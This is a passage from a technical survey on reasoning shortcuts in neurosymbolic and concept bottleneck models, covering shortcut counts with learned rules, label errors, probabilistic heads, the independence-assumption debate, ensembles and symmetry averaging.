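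With one labeled image per concept and ten runs per task, digit accuracy was 96% on the even-odd task and 99% on 4-by-4 Sudoku boards. An earlier method that searches for valid concept vectors without prototypes reached 27% and 32%. Much of that gap probably reflects the labeled images, which do not guide the earlier method's search. In Sudoku, no method can distinguish the 24 renamings of the digits using only the labels "valid" and "invalid". The comparison with Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes is more informative about the new loss. Galván-López and colleagues report concept accuracy at least as high, with up to 50% less training time per epoch, so the advantage over the older prototype method is mainly convenience and speed.

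All these experiments use a label rule that is known in advance. If the model also learns the rule, a label for one concept no longer provides information about other concepts in the same way.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label does more damage when there are fewer labels. Suppose an annotator in the even-odd task records a 4 as a 5. The sums then force the head to report 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 for the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so one mistake makes all five even digits wrong while every sum stays correct. If the annotator had recorded a 3 instead, the head would have to report $-1$ for a 0. No map could fit both the label and the sums, and the developer would at least see the conflict.

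A second label in the same group is redundant in the count, but it would expose the first mistake, since an 8 correctly labeled as 8 is incompatible with a 4 labeled as 5. A developer who removes all redundant labels to save annotations can no longer detect errors. With one label for each of ten digits and an error rate of 5%, the chance that all ten labels are right is only about 60%.

BDD-OIA has detectable annotation errors. In many frames where the car could turn left, the annotators marked the concepts that permit the turn as absent. The rule can't produce "turn left" from such concepts, so no head can fit both the concept labels and the task labels. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog with concept labels for every frame, the overall concept score rose from 39.4 to 60.5, but the action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. For left turns, the model still collapsed the concepts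 because it had learned to predict the mislabeled ones as absent.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model can annotate every training image, so developers who use one have plenty of labels. But unlike a human annotator's occasional slips, its mistakes can recur whenever the same concept appears. Let $\gamma(g)$ be the concept vector that such a model assigns to images with true concepts $g$. A head that fits these labels perfectly has the concept map $\alpha = \gamma$. The labels then identify the learned concepts exactly, but these are the vision-language model's concepts, which may differ from $g$, and labeling more images with the same model would not change them.

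If $\gamma$ preserves the task labels, as when a model classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the training data contain no sign of the error. Otherwise, a developer can find some of the errors before training by applying the known label rule to the supplied concepts and checking for images where the result differs from the task label.

Human labels are useful here for checking the supplied labels, an approach close to that of *Concepts Worth Having*. The check should be stratified by concept value. If a vision-language model mislabels 10% of the images that show a concept value, a person who inspects 29 randomly chosen images of that value has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The inspector must choose these images by what they show rather than by the model's labels, because someone who looks only at images labeled "pedestrian" won't find the pedestrians the model missed.

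## When the rule from concepts to labels is also learned

All the counts so far assume that developers supply the label rule. They can do that for traffic law or arithmetic, but nobody has an exact formula that turns x-ray findings into an arthritis grade. Ordinary concept bottleneck models, including those of Koh and colleagues, therefore learn the rule $\beta$ along with the concepts. A perfect fit then requires only that

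$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the support.}$$

Since both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown, an error in one can compensate for an error in the other. Suppose the head in the XOR task flips the first bit and leaves the second unchanged. The true rule would get every label wrong, but a learned rule can still predict every label correctly by outputting 1 when the reported bits are equal.

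### Renamings and joint shortcuts

This flip is only a renaming, so the pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ still has what Bortolotti and colleagues call the intended semantics. The rule undoes the head's change before applying $\beta^*$:

$$\alpha(g) = (1 - g_1,\; g_2), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*(1 - c_1,\; c_2).$$

Such a pair gives the correct label for every combination of concepts, including combinations that never occurred in training.

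A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a pair of learned concepts and a learned rule that fits every training label but lacks the intended semantics. Sometimes the rule is right and the concepts are wrong, as in the shortcuts of the earlier sections. The rule can also be wrong when the concepts are right, but only if some concept combinations are missing from training, because correct concepts and correct labels for every combination determine the entire rule. For example, if (1,1) never occurs in the XOR task, the training labels fit both XOR and OR, even if the model predicts both bits perfectly. It is also possible for both the concepts and the rule to be wrong.

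### Counting pairs

Bortolotti and colleagues count joint shortcuts by adding up all the pairs that fit and subtracting the harmless ones:

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{\beta \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the support}\} - C.$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of rules that the model can learn, and $C$ is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. For an unrestricted head, $C$ is the number of ways to recode each concept's values, multiplied by the number of ways to reorder concepts that have equally many values. Two binary concepts give $C = 2! \cdot 2! \cdot 2! = 8$. For a restricted head, $C$ should include only the recodings and reorderings that the head can realize. The formula counts pairs with definite outputs, but if the rule meets a further condition, a count of zero also rules out shortcuts in models that output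 probabilities.

In the XOR task, suppose the learned rule outputs 1 for $m$ of the four possible concept vectors. There are $\binom{4}{m}$ such rules. The head can send each of the two inputs with label 1 to any of those $m$ vectors, and each of the two inputs with label 0 to any of the other $4 - m$. With an unrestricted head, the number of fitting pairs is therefore

$$\sum_{m=1}^{3} \binom{4}{m}\, m^2 (4-m)^2 = 36 + 96 + 36 = 168.$$

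Only 8 of these are renamings, so the other 160 are joint shortcuts. In one of them, the head itself computes the exclusive or and outputs it as the first bit, and the second bit is always 0. The bottleneck therefore contains only the answer, which the rule copies from the first bit.

Some of the 168 pairs differ only in how the rule labels vectors that the head never outputs. Ignoring these differences leaves 84 concept maps that fit some rule.

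### With a factorized head, mostly the names are lost

A factorized head reduces the 168 pairs to 4, all of which are renamings. Each part of the head can either copy or flip its bit, and the rule changes to match.

The earlier argument that a factorized head cannot merge values with different effects on the label does not depend on the rule being the true one. So if every combination of concept values occurs in training, and every two values of each concept lead to different labels in some context, a factorized head and a learned rule can only rename the concepts. If two values of a concept never lead to different labels, the head can merge them, so a joint shortcut exists.

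The table counts concept maps, and treats rules that differ only on unused vectors as the same.

| Task and head | Maps that fit the true rule | Maps that fit some rule | Renamings among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit XOR, unrestricted | 16 | 84 | 8 |
| Two-bit XOR, separate heads | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Car with two concepts, unrestricted | 27 | 108 | 8 |
| Car with two concepts, separate heads | 1 | 4 | 4 |
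| Parity of two digits from 0 to 3, separate heads | 512 | 7,056 | 576 |
| Parity of two digits from 0 to 3, shared head | 32 | 84 | 24 |
| Sum of two digits from 0 to 9, shared head | 1 | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |

Digit addition shows how much ambiguity a learned rule adds in the best case. The doubles 0+0 to 9+9 have ten different sums, so a shared head must give the ten digits ten different outputs. It can do this in $10!$ ways, each with exactly one rule that adds the digits correctly. Sum labels alone identify the digits when the true rule is given, but when the rule is learned they leave the digits' names undetermined, and an annotator has to label nine of the ten digits to recover them.

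For the parity task, the only requirement on a shared head is that it never gives an even digit and an odd digit the same output. Of the 84 maps that meet this requirement, 24 keep all four digits distinct. The other 60 merge digits and are joint shortcuts.

An unrestricted head leaves much more ambiguity, and no amount of label information can remove it. Suppose each concept vector has its own label. A fixed rule would then identify the concepts exactly. With a learned rule, the head can still permute the vectors in any way and the rule can undo the permutation, as Bortolotti and colleagues note in their analysis of training on several tasks. For two bits there are $4! = 24$ permutations, but only 8 are renamings. One of the others gives a head that reports the first bit correctly and replaces the second with the exclusive or of both. This head loses no information, but its second output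 doesn't correspond to any single concept.

### The published counts

To measure how learning the rule affects the number of shortcuts, Bortolotti and colleagues extended the counting program count-rss to pairs and applied it to the parity task with small sets of digits. They describe the digits as running from 0 to $N$, but their results match digits from 0 to $N-1$. The results also match twice the number of maps for a shared head, probably because the program lets the head report the two digits in either order. For $N = 4$, a shared head has 32 maps that fit the true rule, and the published number of shortcuts is $2 \cdot 32 - 1 = 63$.

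The joint count for $N = 4$ uses the same method. A rule assigns a label to each of the 16 pairs of reported digits. If the head merges all even digits into one value and all odd digits into another, it produces only 4 of those pairs, so the rule's other 12 entries can be either label. Each of the 12 such heads therefore fits with $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ rules. Adding the heads that use three or four values gives 55,320 fitting head-rule pairs. Doubling that number and subtracting $2 \cdot 24$ renamings leaves 110,592.

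| $N$ | Shortcuts with the true rule, published | By hand | Joint shortcuts, published | By hand | Joint shortcuts without unused entries, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 384 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 63 | $1.11 \times 10^5$ | 110,592 | 127 |
| 5 | 370 | 359 | $1.16 \times 10^8$ | $1.16 \times 10^8$ | 1,400 |
| 8 | $2.62 \times 10^5$ | 262,143 | $5.39 \times 10^{20}$ | $5.26 \times 10^{20}$ | $4.21 \times 10^6$ |

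The published values come from Bortolotti and colleagues, who used an approximate model counter for the harder cases. These values differ from the hand counts by no more than the reported errors.

The jump from 63 to about 110,000 exaggerates the problem. Nearly all of the increase comes from rule entries that the head never uses, which affect neither the concepts nor any prediction. Without them, there are about twice as many joint shortcuts as ordinary ones for $N = 4$, and about 16 times as many for $N = 8$. This comparison is rough because the count with the true rule includes renamings as shortcuts, while the joint count leaves them out. The larger number would matter if training picked a pair uniformly at random, since 49,152 of the 55,320 pairs for $N = 4$ merge the digits into two values.

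### Concept labels no longer carry over

For XOR with a factorized head, a label on either bit was enough when the rule was fixed. When the rule is learned, a label on the first bit leaves two possible maps, one of which flips the second bit, so the annotator has to label both bits.

Labels in the parity task can also constrain the head less when the rule is learned. Suppose an annotator labels the digits 0 and 1, and the four digits share a head. With the true rule, the head could only report a 2 as 0 or 2, because the output had to have the same parity as 0. A learned rule can treat the output 3 as even, so the head can now report a 2 as 0, 2 or 3, and similarly a 3 as 1, 2 or 3. The outputs for 2 and 3 must differ, which leaves $3 \cdot 3 - 2 = 7$ maps. If the annotator labels 0 and 2 instead, the head can report each odd digit as 1 or 3, which leaves 4 maps.

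| Labeled digits | Maps left, true rule | Maps left, learned rule | One-to-one maps left, true rule | One-to-one maps left, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 84 | 8 | 24 |
| 0 and 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

So spreading the labels across the two parity strata is worse than putting both in one stratum. Even when something prevents merging, spreading them no longer helps, whereas with the true rule it made two labels sufficient. The strata were useful because the true rule determined which outputs counted as even. When the rule is learned, that has to be inferred from the labels too.

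These counts concern which maps remain possible in principle. Labels on both even and odd digits may still help during training in ways the counts don't measure.

### Teaching the rule directly

A developer who can't supply the whole rule may still know parts of it. *Rule supervision*, which Bortolotti and colleagues call knowledge distillation, trains the rule on pairs of true concepts and labels, without any images. Each pair adds the condition $\beta(g) = \beta^*(g)$ for one concept vector. Any image that already has both concept labels and a task label provides such a pair. Experts can provide others by correcting a model's concepts and stating what the label should be.

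Rule supervision can replace concept labels when only the concepts' names are missing. In digit addition, the fact that 3 + 3 = 6 forces the output "3" to stand for images of a 3, because two images of the same digit sum to 6 only if both show a 3. Nine such facts replace nine labeled digits.

But supervising the rule on every combination of concept values is only equivalent to knowing the rule from the start. For the parity of ten digits, a shared head would still have about 19.5 million admissible maps.

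Concept labels have the opposite weakness. If annotators label every concept in every training image, the head is correct on the training data, but the rule is still undetermined for concept combinations that don't occur there. Suppose every knee in the training set has both a bone spur and a narrow joint space, or neither. A learned rule could then compute the grade from the joint space alone. If a radiologist later corrected the spur value on a new x-ray, the grade would not change.

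### Models that learn both parts

Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether trained models learn joint shortcuts. They mainly studied an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on task labels alone. For the digit tasks, its rule had a weight for every combination of two predicted digits, since a linear layer was not expressive enough. They compared it with Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns the rule as a truth table and applies it using fuzzy logic, and with a variant that uses probabilities instead. As a reference, they included DeepProbLog, which was given the true rule. In all the digit models, the same network was used for both digits.

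The concept values learned this way have no names, so they can't be scored directly. Bortolotti and colleagues first matched them to the annotated values with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the assignment with the highest overall correlation, and then computed F1 scores for the concepts. To score the learned rule, they fed it the true concepts, translated by the same assignment. Renaming the concept values therefore does not lower a model's scores. They also measured *collapse*, the share of concept values that the model never uses. All these measures range from 0 to 1.

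| Task and model | Labels | Concepts | Collapse | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums: DeepProbLog, true rule | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | given |
| Digit sums: concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Digit sums: Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Digit sums: probabilistic variant | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Parity of the sum: DeepProbLog, true rule | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | given |
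| Parity of the sum: concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Parity of the sum: Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Parity of the sum: probabilistic variant | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The results on digit sums agree with the theory. Only renamings fit, and after matching, both the concepts and the rule are nearly perfect. But the concept bottleneck model in the table had a small entropy term in its loss. Without that term, its label score was still 0.98, but its concept score dropped to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37. Evidently, even when a task has no joint shortcuts, a model that fits the labels well but not perfectly can learn poor concepts.

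On parity, the scores are close to what the simplest joint shortcut would produce. A head that outputs one value for all even digits and another for all odd digits leaves eight of the ten values unused, so its collapse is 0.80. Matching can pair these two values with only two digits. Each value is output for every image of its matched digit, but four out of five of its outputs are wrong, so the F1 score for that digit is 1/3. The other eight digits score 0, which brings the average to 0.07, the same as Deep Symbolic Learning and its variant. The rule scores also fit this shortcut. The head uses only 4 of the rule's 100 entries, so training leaves the other 96 arbitrary, and an arbitrary rule gets about half of all parities right.

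DeepProbLog, which had the true rule, merged fewer digits. Part of the difference may be due to the models' different code and optimizers.

Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the merging to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest solution that fits. This is plausible because only 12 of the 84 maps for four digits merge the digits completely. But according to the published counts, those 12 account for most of the fitting pairs once unused rule entries are included, so the experiments can't separate a preference for simple solutions from the large number of collapsed ones.

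### Rendered scenes and driving

The third task used rendered scenes from CLEVR with two to four objects. A detector cropped the objects, and the head predicted the shape, color, material and size of each. Each scene belonged to one of three classes, defined by rules such as "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere". These rules mention only two of the eight colors, so the labels don't distinguish among the other six.

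The concept bottleneck model scored 0.99 on the classes, 0.19 on the concepts and 0.01 on the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues tested the rule on 100 randomly chosen combinations of concept values. DeepProbLog, which was given the true rule, scored only 0.25 on the concepts, so most of the shortfall in the concept score on this task doesn't come from having to learn the rule.

The results on the driving dataset BDD-OIA are less clear. The concept bottleneck model scored 0.62 on actions, 0.43 on concepts and 0.42 on the rule, while DeepProbLog scored 0.69 on actions and 0.44 on concepts. Collapse was 0.88 for DeepProbLog but only 0.06 for the bottleneck model. Bortolotti and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck model's collapse was so low because the model fit poorly. Its low concept score is therefore weak evidence of a joint shortcut, which by definition fits all the labels.

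### A rule that fails on new combinations

To see what joint shortcuts do outside the training combinations, Bortolotti and colleagues removed a quarter of the digit pairs from the parity task. The training set contained pairs of two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The test set contained the missing pairs, an even digit followed by an odd one.

A simple joint shortcut fits this training set. The head outputs 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, and the rule subtracts the right digit's output from the left digit's. The difference is 0 for two digits of the same parity and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, which matches every training label. For an even digit followed by an odd one, the difference is $-1$, which isn't a valid label.

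They trained concept bottleneck models with and without concept labels for all digits, and with and without full rule supervision.

| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Labels, training combinations | Labels, missing combinations | Rule, missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

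Every missing pair has an odd sum, so a score of 0.01 means that the models answered "even" almost every time, which is worse than guessing. Full concept labels raised the score only to 0.40, as expected, because the training data leave 25 entries of the rule unconstrained. Even when the digits are perfect, $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) different rules agree with all the training data. Only the models with both kinds of supervision handled the missing pairs. Their rule score still varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.27, and Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that even these models lack the intended semantics.

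The second row is puzzling because the true parity rule gives the same answer for an even digit followed by an odd one as for the reverse order, which does occur in training. Since one network processes both digits, a model with definite outputs and the true rule for all 100 pairs could not have failed on the missing pairs. Perhaps the models never fitted the rule examples, or their heads spread probability over several digits in a way that bypassed the rule. The rule examples might also have left out the missing combinations, but that would make it hard to explain how the models in the last row learned them.

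For this task, a developer who knows that the order of the digits doesn't matter could build that into the rule. With a shared head, the model would then have to label every missing pair correctly, even without concept labels or rule examples. The head could still merge digits, so this would fix the predictions but not the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues did not test this remedy, but they name constraints on the rule as a direction for future work.

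### The usual remedies

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the concept bottleneck model with the remedies used when the rule is fixed. On the full parity task, they varied the share of concept labels from none to all, adding two digits at a time, and combined them with an entropy penalty, reconstruction, a contrastive penalty, or all three. Concept labels improved the concepts and the rule and reduced collapse. The other remedies didn't improve the concept or rule scores, alone or together. Rule supervision didn't help either, as expected from the counts for a task with so many shortcuts under the true rule. Apart from concept labels, only the contrastive penalty helped consistently, by reducing collapse. Results on CLEVR were similar.

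In theory, reconstruction should have worked. With a factorized head and all combinations in training, if the model can't merge digits, its concepts can differ from the true digits only by renaming, whatever the labels are. But Bortolotti and colleagues gave the reconstruction loss a weight of 0.01 and the concept-label loss a weight of 1, and the style variables could also encode the digit. The failure may therefore come from these settings, so it doesn't refute the argument.

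The contrastive penalty could reduce collapse without improving the concepts because the collapse measure counts how many values the head uses, not whether each value belongs to one digit. A head that keeps all digits distinct can only rename them, but a head can also use every value and still mix digits. For example, it could report slanted 2s as 2 and upright 2s as 4, and do the same in reverse for 4s. The labels would stay correct because both digits are even. Another model in the experiments, a self-explainable neural network that adjusts its rule to each input, had a collapse of 0.01 on the parity task but a concept score of only 0.49.

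## Probabilistic concept heads and the step from counts to guarantees

The counts so far cover only concept maps that send each true concept vector to a single predicted one, but trained heads output probabilities. For example, if a head gives every 4 a 60% chance of being a 4 and a 40% chance of being a 9, none of the counts include its concept map. A count of 1 guarantees something about trained models only if it also rules out such maps.

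### Mixtures of maps under a fixed rule

For a fixed rule, Proposition 3 in the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues closes most of this gap. It concerns methods such as DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, which compute the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of the concept vectors that lead to it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c:\, \beta^*(c) = y} p(c \mid x).$$

According to the first part of the proposition, any mixture of maps that fit the labels perfectly also fits them perfectly. In the XOR task, suppose a head follows the intended map with weight 0.7 and the map that flips both bits with weight 0.3. For two 0s, it outputs (0,0) with probability 0.7 and (1,1) with probability 0.3. Both vectors have label 0, so the correct label still gets probability 1. A single shortcut therefore gives infinitely many probabilistic ones, one for each choice of weights, provided the head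 can express them.

The second part is the converse. If the input reveals the true concepts and these determine the label, every perfect fit is a mixture of definite maps that fit. The correct label gets probability 1 only if the head puts all its probability on vectors with that label. Drawing one output for each concept vector $g$ from the head's distribution therefore gives a definite map that gets every label right, and the head is the average of these maps. So if the identity is the only definite map that fits, a perfectly fitting head must output the true concepts with certainty. This conclusion also holds for factorized and shared heads, where one draws an output for each concept value instead of each vector.

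The third part is a warning about the assumption that concepts determine the label. Suppose a car's only concept is the color of the traffic light. Red means stop, green means go, and yellow allows either, with the model assigning equal probability to each. If drivers in the data stop at 80% of yellow lights, a head that correctly reports "yellow" gives stopping a probability of only 0.5. A head that instead reports "red" with probability 0.6 and "yellow" with probability 0.4 at these lights predicts $0.6 + 0.4 \cdot 0.5 = 0.8$, which fits the data exactly. No definite map fits as well, so all the best-fitting heads get yellow lights wrong, and a count of definite maps would not reveal this error.

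### When a learned rule reads the probabilities

A learned rule can fit the labels in another way, because its output may depend on the probabilities themselves. Suppose the car has the single concept "pedestrian" and must stop exactly when there is one. If the head's outputs are definite, only the correct map and its renaming fit the labels. But a head could output "pedestrian" with probability 1 when there is one and with probability 1/2 when there isn't. A rule with a hidden layer can learn to map 1/2 to "go", which makes every label correct even though the head gives even odds of a pedestrian on every empty road.

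Bortolotti and colleagues exclude such models with a condition that they call *extremality*. Let $\omega(p)$ be the label probabilities that the rule computes from a distribution $p$ over concept vectors, and let $\delta_c$ be the distribution that puts everything on $c$. For any two vectors $c$ and $c'$ with different most likely labels, and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, they require

$$\max_y \omega(\lambda \delta_c + (1-\lambda)\delta_{c'})_y \le \max\left(\max_y \omega(\delta_c)_y,\; \max_y \omega(\delta_{c'})_y\right).$$

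A model that spreads probability over the two vectors is never more certain of a label than it would be with the better vector alone. Their Theorem 3.8 then turns the shortcut count into a guarantee. If the input reveals the concepts, the concepts determine the label, and there are no definite joint shortcuts, then every model that satisfies extremality and reaches maximum likelihood has the intended semantics.

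The inequality must be strict. The pedestrian rule satisfies the version with $\le$ if it is also certain of "go" after a definite "no pedestrian", because all the probabilities involved are then 1. When the inequality is strict and every combination of concepts occurs in training, the argument is roughly as follows. At maximum likelihood, each correct label has probability 1, so the head can't divide its probability between vectors with different labels. Every vector it might output for a given $g$ therefore has the correct label under the learned rule. Any definite map that picks one of these vectors for each $g$ also fits, and it must be a renaming because there are no joint shortcuts.

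Suppose the head had two possible outputs for some $g$. Then there would be two such definite maps that differ only at $g$. A renaming uses every concept vector exactly once, so changing one output makes two inputs share a vector, and the result is not a renaming. The head must therefore have exactly one possible output for each $g$. For a factorized head, the same reasoning applies to each part separately.

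The strict condition holds when the rule computes a label probability for each concept vector and averages these using the head's probabilities as weights, as probabilistic logic does. A mixture of two vectors that favor different labels is then always less certain than the more certain of the two. A linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, also satisfies the condition when there are two labels, but it can fail with three. Suppose the scores for the three labels are $(2, -10, 1)$ for one concept vector and $(-10, 2, 1)$ for another. Each vector gives its favored label a probability of about 73%. An even mixture has the scores $(-4, -4, 1)$, which give the third label a probability of about 99%, so the head can encode the third label by splitting its probability evenly between the two vectors. Bortolotti and colleagues say that extremality does not hold for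 concept bottleneck models in general but does hold for popular architectures, including most of those they tested.

The premise of zero joint shortcuts is harder to meet. If the head is unrestricted, a learned rule can undo even permutations of the concept vectors that are not renamings. The theorem can therefore apply to models with several concepts only if something, such as factorization or concept labels, restricts the head. Digit addition with a shared head meets the premise.

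### Independent outputs are not a factorized map

Conditionally independent outputs are a separate property, which even an unrestricted head can have. They restrict only the probabilities that a head can assign to whole concept vectors for one input:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(c_i \mid x).$$

In the XOR task, a factorized head leaves two maps, the identity and the double flip, and the labels contain no evidence for one over the other. A head whose probabilities reflected this would respond to two 0s with probability 1/2 for (0,0) and 1/2 for (1,1). Independent outputs can't express that. If the head reports 1 for the two bits with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability of the correct label for two equal bits is

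$$p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

When both probabilities are 1/2, each of the four vectors has probability 1/4 and the correct label has probability 1/2. This probability reaches 1 only when both probabilities are 0 or both are 1. Training on the labels therefore pushes the head toward one of the two maps, and the initial weights and the order of the examples determine which. Both maps remain admissible, so the head's certainty after training is not evidence that the concepts are right.

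van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained 20 such models on pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, with one network reading each image. All 20 learned to predict the XOR label. Nine read the digits correctly and 11 flipped every digit, about what one would expect from tossing a coin.

### What independence rules out in general

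The year before, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. A distribution with independent outputs satisfies a logical constraint with probability 1 exactly when the concepts it is certain about already guarantee the constraint. Such a partial assignment is called an *implicant*. If a traffic light can't be red and green at once, "not red" and "not green" are both implicants. The head must therefore rule out one of the colors completely, so it can't split its probability evenly between "only red" and "only green". For XOR, no single bit guarantees the label, so the head must be certain of both.

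Independence also makes the loss harder to minimize. For a digit sum of 9, each of the ten possible pairs is an isolated minimum, and a head with independent outputs can move between them only by passing through a higher loss. If the head can assign any probabilities to whole vectors, the loss is convex in those probabilities and has no such barriers. It need not be convex in a neural network's weights, however.

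The 2025 paper applies the theorem to shortcuts. It defines the *confusion set* of a true vector $g$ as all the vectors that the admissible maps assign to $g$. Independent outputs can spread probability over a whole confusion set only if the set fixes the values of certain concepts and includes every combination of values for the others. For instance, if the label is the first bit, the head can represent uncertainty about the second. In the digit-parity task, it can represent uncertainty between 0 and 2, but not about whether it reports even digits as odd ones. Independent outputs can express every possible weighting of the maps only if each confusion set contains either one vector or two that differ in a single concept.

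### A dispute about whether independence matters

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) disagree in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, tracing the earlier conclusions to a nonstandard loss that leaves out negative examples (inputs that violate the constraint). In their experiments, independence even helped by preventing a winner-take-all effect, in which one of several acceptable answers crowds out the rest.

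van Krieken and colleagues reply that the test problem had no shortcuts. It uses pairs of 0s and 1s, and the label is 0 only if both digits are 1. With a head that reads one image at a time, those pairs identify the 1s, and the mixed pairs then identify the 0s. They compared three kinds of heads on this problem and on XOR. The independent head reads each digit separately. The joint head reads both images together and has one output for each of the four digit pairs. The autoregressive head predicts one digit and then the other given the first. They trained each head in two ways, with the ordinary label loss and with a loss that pulls it toward equal probabilities for all concept vectors with the correct label.

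The table shows the percentage of correct concepts and the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap, in percent, between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Head and loss | No shortcuts: correct | No shortcuts: calibration error | XOR: correct | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, label loss | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Independent, equal-probability loss | 46.3 | 30.2 | 46.3 | 28.7 |
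| Joint, label loss | 69.3 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Joint, equal-probability loss | 75.7 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, label loss | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, equal-probability loss | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

The joint head's poor result on the first problem is consistent with the counts. This head is unrestricted, and three pairs of digits share a label, so 27 maps fit the labels, compared with one for a head that processes each image separately. The autoregressive head does as well as the independent one, so independent probabilities did not make the problem easy. This supports the reply to Faronius and Dos Martires.

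Removing independence isn't enough for good calibration either. With the label loss, the autoregressive head was as overconfident on XOR as the independent one. In the 2024 paper, heads that could express any distribution also drifted toward definite answers during gradient descent on the traffic light constraint. The equal-probability loss counteracts this on XOR, where the vectors that share a label are exactly the confusion set. On the problem without shortcuts, it does harm because it spreads probability over three digit pairs even though the concepts are identifiable. No combination of head and loss in the table does well on both problems, so a developer would have to know whether the task has shortcuts before choosing a loss. With independent outputs, the equal-probability loss also ruins the label predictions. On XOR, it drives the probability of each bit to 1/2, and label accuracy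 was 51%.

### Ensembles

One way to express uncertainty with factorized concept heads is to train several and average their outputs. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) do this in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, adding a penalty that pushes the heads' concept distributions apart. For XOR, one head can learn the identity and another the double flip. For the input (0,0), their average gives (0,0) and (1,1) probability 1/2 each, and the label still has probability 1.

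The number of members limits what an ensemble can express. In the XOR task with $k$ bits and separate heads, the heads can flip any even number of bits, so each confusion set contains $2^{k-1}$ vectors. A member with independent outputs can cover only one of these vectors for a given input, so three bits need four members and ten bits need 512.

Song and Hoehndorf (2026) tested a three-member BEARS ensemble. Its calibration error was 18.4% on a six-concept version of the driving dataset BDD-OIA, compared with 34.6% for DeepProbLog, and 11.8% on MNIST-Half, compared with 23.3%. Its concept F1 scores were about the same as those of single heads, as expected from a method that represents ambiguity without resolving it. But on a third task, with three binary concepts, the ensemble's calibration error was higher than DeepProbLog's (17.7% against 10.5%), and its concept F1 score fell from 77.5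 to 52.1 out of 100. Single heads often learned good concepts on this task, and the penalty may have pushed ensemble members away from them.

Forced diversity had a similar drawback when Bortolotti and colleagues combined BEARS with a learned rule. On the parity task, the concept score rose from 0.07 to 0.30, and the share of unused concept values fell from 0.80 to 0.22. But on digit sums, where the solutions that fit differ only in how they name the concepts, the label score dropped from 0.91 to 0.76.

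### Diffusion models

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), also by van Krieken and colleagues, builds the dependence between concepts into a single masked diffusion model, which starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in over several steps. At each step, it predicts the hidden concepts independently, given the input and the concepts already filled in. For two 0s in the XOR task, it could fill in the first bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then match the second bit to it. The complete vector would then be (0,0) half the time and (1,1) the other half. Each step still uses independent probabilities, so the efficient methods for computing with logical rules remain usable.

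This design allows calibrated uncertainty but doesn't force it. The network can still learn to fill in the first bit with certainty, and every label would be correct.

### Averaging over symmetries

If the ambiguity comes from known symmetries, a developer can add the uncertainty after training. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, consider the group $S$ of one-to-one relabelings of concept vectors that leave every label unchanged. The vectors that these relabelings can reach from a given vector form its *orbit*, and the paper identifies confusion sets with orbits. Their method replaces the head's output with its average over the group:

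$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\sigma \in S} p(\sigma^{-1}(c) \mid x).$$

For XOR with a factorized head, $S$ contains the identity and the double flip. If the head assigns probability 1 to (1,1), the method changes this to 1/2 each for (1,1) and (0,0). The label probabilities don't change, since each relabeling only moves probability between vectors with the same label. Within an orbit, only equal probabilities stay the same under every relabeling, so the method needs no further training to reach them.

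An experiment tested this on single digits from 0 to 5 with three labels: one for 0, one for 1 and 2, and one for 3, 4 and 5. The labels identify 0 but leave the other digits ambiguous within their groups.

| Method | Models | Training epochs | Label accuracy | Calibration error on the ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 1 | 4 | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| The same head, averaged over symmetries | 1 | 4 | 99.6 | 1.3 |
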